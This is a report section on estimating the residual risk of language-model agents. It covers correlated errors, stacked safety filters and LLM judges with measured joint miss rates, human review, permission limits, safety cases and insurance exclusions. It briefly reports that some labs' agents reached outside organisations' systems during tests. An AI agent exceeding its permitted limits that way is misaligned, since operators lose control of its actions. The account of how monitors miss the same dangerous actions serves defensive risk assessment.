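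Random choice is a low baseline for judging how often models make the same error, because some wrong options are plausible to anyone, and a mistake in the answer key makes good models "err" together. The cause matters little to an operator, since a vote fails in the same way whether the models learned from the same faulty pages or chose the same plausible option. If models continue to agree more on wrong answers as they become more accurate, polling several of them will remove a smaller share of their errors.

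### Filters that miss the same cases

An output filter checks each output before it reaches a user or a tool. The filter may be a list of forbidden patterns or another language model. It can stop a harmful output whatever the cause, including a backdoor with an unknown trigger, if it detects the harm in the output.

Many language models built to detect unsafe content do not do so reliably. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested such models, which caught 47.9 percent of the unsafe cases in social media content on average. On Instagram content, their average F1 score was 0.715 for hate speech but 0.273 for people misrepresenting their identity.

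Operators therefore stack several filters. Three filters that each miss 10 percent of harmful outputs would together miss 0.1³, or 0.1 percent, if their misses were independent. But suppose that 5 percent of harmful outputs defeat all three. If c is this shared part, k the number of filters and a the share that each one misses, then

share missed by all = c + (1 − c) × [(a − c) / (1 − c)]ᵏ,

assuming that the other misses are independent. With a = 0.1, c = 0.05 and k = 3, the result is 5.01 percent, and ten filters would still miss 5 percent. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make the same point about methods of training safe models. Ten methods that each fail 10 percent of the time would all fail together one time in ten billion if independent, but one time in ten if perfectly correlated. After comparing seven methods, they tentatively conclude that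 many of the conditions in which these fail are shared.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often filters that check an agent's proposed actions miss the same ones. The test included 560 actions that a filter should block, such as deleting a production database. One filter, a set of 174 text patterns, missed 13.4 percent of these actions. The others were three Claude models used as judges, two of which each missed 10.5 percent. The table compares the share that several combinations of filters missed with the share expected from their separate miss rates. An action counts as caught if a filter referred it to a person.

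| Combination | Expected if misses were independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Three judges | 0.2% | 4.6% |
| Patterns and one judge | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Patterns and three judges | 0.03% | 0.7% |

The third judge caught only three of the 29 actions that got past the first two. The patterns caught 22 of the 26 that got past all three judges. Adding judges from other companies was not much better than adding another Claude model once Yang counted referrals to a person as misses.

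Some actions are harder for every judge to recognise. This difficulty accounted for 32 to 62 percent of the excess joint misses, depending on how Yang measured it. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) suggests another reason, that a judge and the model it checks may have learned from the same data. Outsiders who can't inspect either corpus can't tell how much the two overlap. Kim and colleagues saw a related effect when they used one model to grade another. The grader accepted wrong answers that it would also have given, and so overrated models less accurate than itself.

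The result for patterns is encouraging, but Yang does not claim that it establishes independence, because 560 cases are too few. The patterns also work only for dangers that their writers anticipated. They missed 52.9 percent of a separate set of actions, mostly about cloud services. Adding patterns for cloud services improved the filter's own score, but every newly caught action was already caught by at least some of the judges, and the combined filters missed exactly the same actions as before. An operator therefore learns little about how well a stack of filters works by measuring the accuracy of each one alone.

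None of the actions came from an attacker who adapted to the filters, so the figures say nothing about deliberate evasion.

A judge's miss rate can also change with its version. In Yang's test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 of the 560 dangerous actions and raised a false alarm on 76 of 379 harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 and raised four false alarms. In 50 of 112 batches for another judge, the service supplied a different version from the one requested. An operator who did not check the version might not learn that her filter had become more lenient.

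### Errors over a long task

Agents have more chances to make errors because their tasks take many steps. If each step succeeds independently with probability 0.99 and nobody corrects mistakes, a 100-step task succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent.

That figure is too pessimistic if the agent can recover. Suppose it notices and repairs a share r of its errors before they do damage. The chance of success becomes

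(1 − 0.01 × (1 − r))¹⁰⁰,

which is 82 percent for r = 0.8. A programming agent that runs tests after every change may well recover this often, because a failed test tells it that something is wrong. The figure is also too pessimistic if most errors don't matter. If only five of the 100 steps can spoil the result, the task succeeds 95 percent of the time.

Errors that cluster in certain tasks have a similar effect. If nine tasks in ten are free of errors and every step of the tenth has a 10 percent chance of one, average reliability is still 99 percent per step, but about 90 percent of tasks succeed. This helps the operator less if the failures are always in the same kind of task, such as those about rare diseases.

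Recovering from an error requires a person or a program to notice it in time. An agent that checks its own work uses the same model that made the mistake, so it may make the mistake again. A wrong result can also change what the agent does next and lead to further errors. Some actions, such as deleting records that have no backup, cannot be undone.

An evaluator can avoid the question of independence by using an inequality:

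chance of at least one harmful step ≤ number of steps × average chance of harm per step.

At 1 percent per step and 100 steps, this allows a chance of 100 percent, so it doesn't limit the risk. At one in a million per step, it limits the chance to one in 10,000 per task. To reach one in a million per task, she would need to show one in 100 million per step, which by the rule of three takes 300 million clean steps. Testing 3 million complete tasks takes the same number of steps, but it also lets the agent make and repair its usual mistakes.

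### Human review

A human reviewer can catch errors that every model shares, because she can consult a source that none of them learned from or call the ward. How much she reduces the residual risk depends on how many harmful outputs reach her, how many she recognises and how much time she has for each.

One of the judges in Yang's test, recorded as GPT-5.5, shows how much can depend on the person. It referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a human reviewer and let eight through. If the reviewer stops a share d of the referred actions, the share missed is

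(8 + 47 × (1 − d)) / 560.

This is 1.4 percent if she stops them all, 3.9 percent if she stops 70 percent and 9.8 percent if she stops none. It was the most accurate of the judges by the first figure but ordinary by the last. The choice between the two ways of counting reversed five of Yang's conclusions, each time in favour of the judge that referred the most cases. Yang had no data on real reviewers, so the true value of d is unknown.

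Other evidence suggests that d is below 1 even for careful people. Part of Yang's test material came from a set of 224 actions that an independent annotator relabelled without seeing the original labels. The two sets of labels differed on 31 actions (14 percent), even though the annotator could study written descriptions and had no agent waiting for approval.

Manrique and colleagues had a legal assistant, a specialist and a committee review 1,084 legal questions. The reviewers rejected 42 questions and edited 93 percent of the rest, but they still approved an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)". The researchers found the mistake when they looked at the questions that almost every model had failed. A review like this does not give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many other mistakes remain.

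If an agent proposed 10,000 harmless actions a day, Claude Opus 4.8 would flag about 475 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 2,000, at the false-alarm rates in Yang's test. At one minute per alarm, a reviewer would need about 8 hours a day to check Opus 4.8's alarms and 33 hours to check Sonnet 4.6's. If the agent also proposed one dangerous action a day, she would see hundreds of false alarms for each real one and might well start to approve actions by habit. The operator could reduce her workload by choosing a more lenient judge, but Sonnet 5, which raised four false alarms, missed more than four times as many dangerous actions as Sonnet 4.6.

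One minute is also too little for many answers. In the Colombian study, only about half of the legal provisions the models cited were correct. The others were the wrong provision or did not exist, so a reviewer would have to look up every citation. How relevant an answer seemed would not help her decide which ones to check, because models whose answers seemed more relevant to the question tended to be less correct. Checking the 15 models' 11,055 free-text answers at five minutes each would take more than 900 hours, and the researchers used automatic graders for most of the work.

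### Limits on permissions and network access

Unlike the other safeguards, permission limits don't depend on anybody recognising a harmful output. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, observe that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot but dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. Removing the agent's permission to write removes that danger, whatever the model produces.

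Take an agent that issues refunds. If the payment system rejects any refund above $50 and stops after 100 refunds a day, then

loss from refunds ≤ 100 × $50 = $5,000 a day.

The inequality holds even if every q(x) is 1. It requires no test prompts, assumption of independence or knowledge of the training corpus, and it still holds after an unannounced update of the model. None of the other safeguards has this property. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) recommends access controls for the same reason, since they limit the damage when an agent behaves unexpectedly or an attacker takes it over.

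The payment system has to enforce the limit. An instruction in the prompt to refund no more than $50 is only more text for the model to continue, and the chance that the model ignores it is part of q(x).

It also has to work as intended. Khoo and colleagues give the example of a badly built tool that fails to check a user's identity or permissions before it carries out a privileged action. Suppose that one installation in 100 gives the agent an administrator's account by mistake, with which it could cause a loss of $10 million. The average of the worst possible losses is then

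0.99 × $5,000 + 0.01 × $10,000,000 = $104,950,

about 21 times the intended limit, and nearly all of it comes from the faulty installations. An operator can at least test the limit directly, by trying to issue a refund of $51 from the agent's account. Configuration is ordinary software with a definite right answer, so a few well-chosen tests reveal much more about it than they would about a language model.

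Permitted actions can also combine into an action nobody meant to permit. An agent that is allowed to read patient files and send email can send a patient's file to a stranger, although each permission looks reasonable by itself. Cutting off network access would prevent this, but an agent that searches the web or orders supplies needs some connection. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had reached outside organisations' systems during tests, so even specialist laboratories can fail to keep an agent within its intended limits.

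A language model can cause some harm without being granted any permissions. A chatbot without tools or network access can still tell a nurse the wrong dose. The severity of the harm then depends on what she does with the answer, and the only remaining safeguards depend on recognising the mistake.

### How to state the residual risk

Dixon (2026), in *Belief at Risk*, offers a simple formula for the effect of all controls together:

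residual risk = (1 − κ) × risk without controls, with κ = 1 − incidents after / incidents before.

If a human approval step cuts unauthorised actions from 100 a year to 20, κ is 0.8 and a fifth of the risk remains. Dixon calls this part of the framework preliminary, and it works best for frequent, visible incidents. If an organisation had two serious incidents before it introduced a control and none in the year after, κ would be 1 and the residual risk would be zero, even though the drop could easily be due to chance. Neither count includes errors that nobody notices. Dixon also suggests weighting each category of risk by its past losses, which would give no weight to a kind of disaster that has not happened yet.

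Garcia-Lorite and Merino propose measuring the remaining risk by running the model repeatedly with its controls in place, multiplying the frequency of each kind of response by its cost, and adding up the results. This method doesn't require waiting for incidents, but they acknowledge that rare responses may never appear in the sample, and those may be the costly ones.

In aviation, medical devices and defence software, developers must present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes the approach as useful for general-purpose AI because it makes the developer responsible for showing that the risk stays below a limit set by the regulator. The report also recommends overlapping layers of defence, but warns that they are unlikely to be sufficient on their own.

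A safety case can combine the evidence from several layers, provided that it states what each number assumes. Imagine an agent that has completed 10,000 randomly chosen tasks without proposing a dangerous action. With 97.5 percent confidence, it proposes one in at most 3.7 tasks per 10,000. Its operator uses the patterns and the judge from Yang's test, which together missed seven of 560 dangerous actions. With 97.5 percent confidence, they miss at most 2.6 percent. Both limits hold together with at least 95 percent confidence, and their product is

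0.00037 × 0.026 ≈ 0.0000096,

or about ten dangerous actions per million tasks. If permissions cap the damage at $5,000 per task, the expected loss is at most about 5 cents per task.

The 2.6 percent is the weakest part of this argument. It applies only if the agent's dangerous actions resemble the 560 in the test, and the operator cannot check this, having seen no dangerous actions in 10,000 tasks. If neither filter recognises any of these actions, the limit returns to 370 per million tasks, and the expected loss to as much as $1.85 per task. A cautious safety case would therefore give both limits and name the changes, such as a new model version or a new type of task, after which neither holds.

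### How insurers have responded

An insurer that covers a company's liability takes on part of its residual risk and has to price it. Since late 2025, some insurers have tried to avoid doing this for AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities from corporate policies. AIG told the newspaper it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for much of the American insurance market, prepared optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies, available from January 2026.

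These filings show that insurers want the option to refuse cover, but not how many customers have lost it. Insurers are reportedly worried more about shared failures than about the size of any one claim. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb a loss of about $400 million at a single company, but not a fault in an AI agent that caused 10,000 losses at once. Insurance works by pooling losses that mostly happen independently. If thousands of customers use the same model, one fault can bring all their claims in the same year, just as the 100 applications in the earlier example all failed on the same day. Premiums that cover an average year's claims would not be enough.
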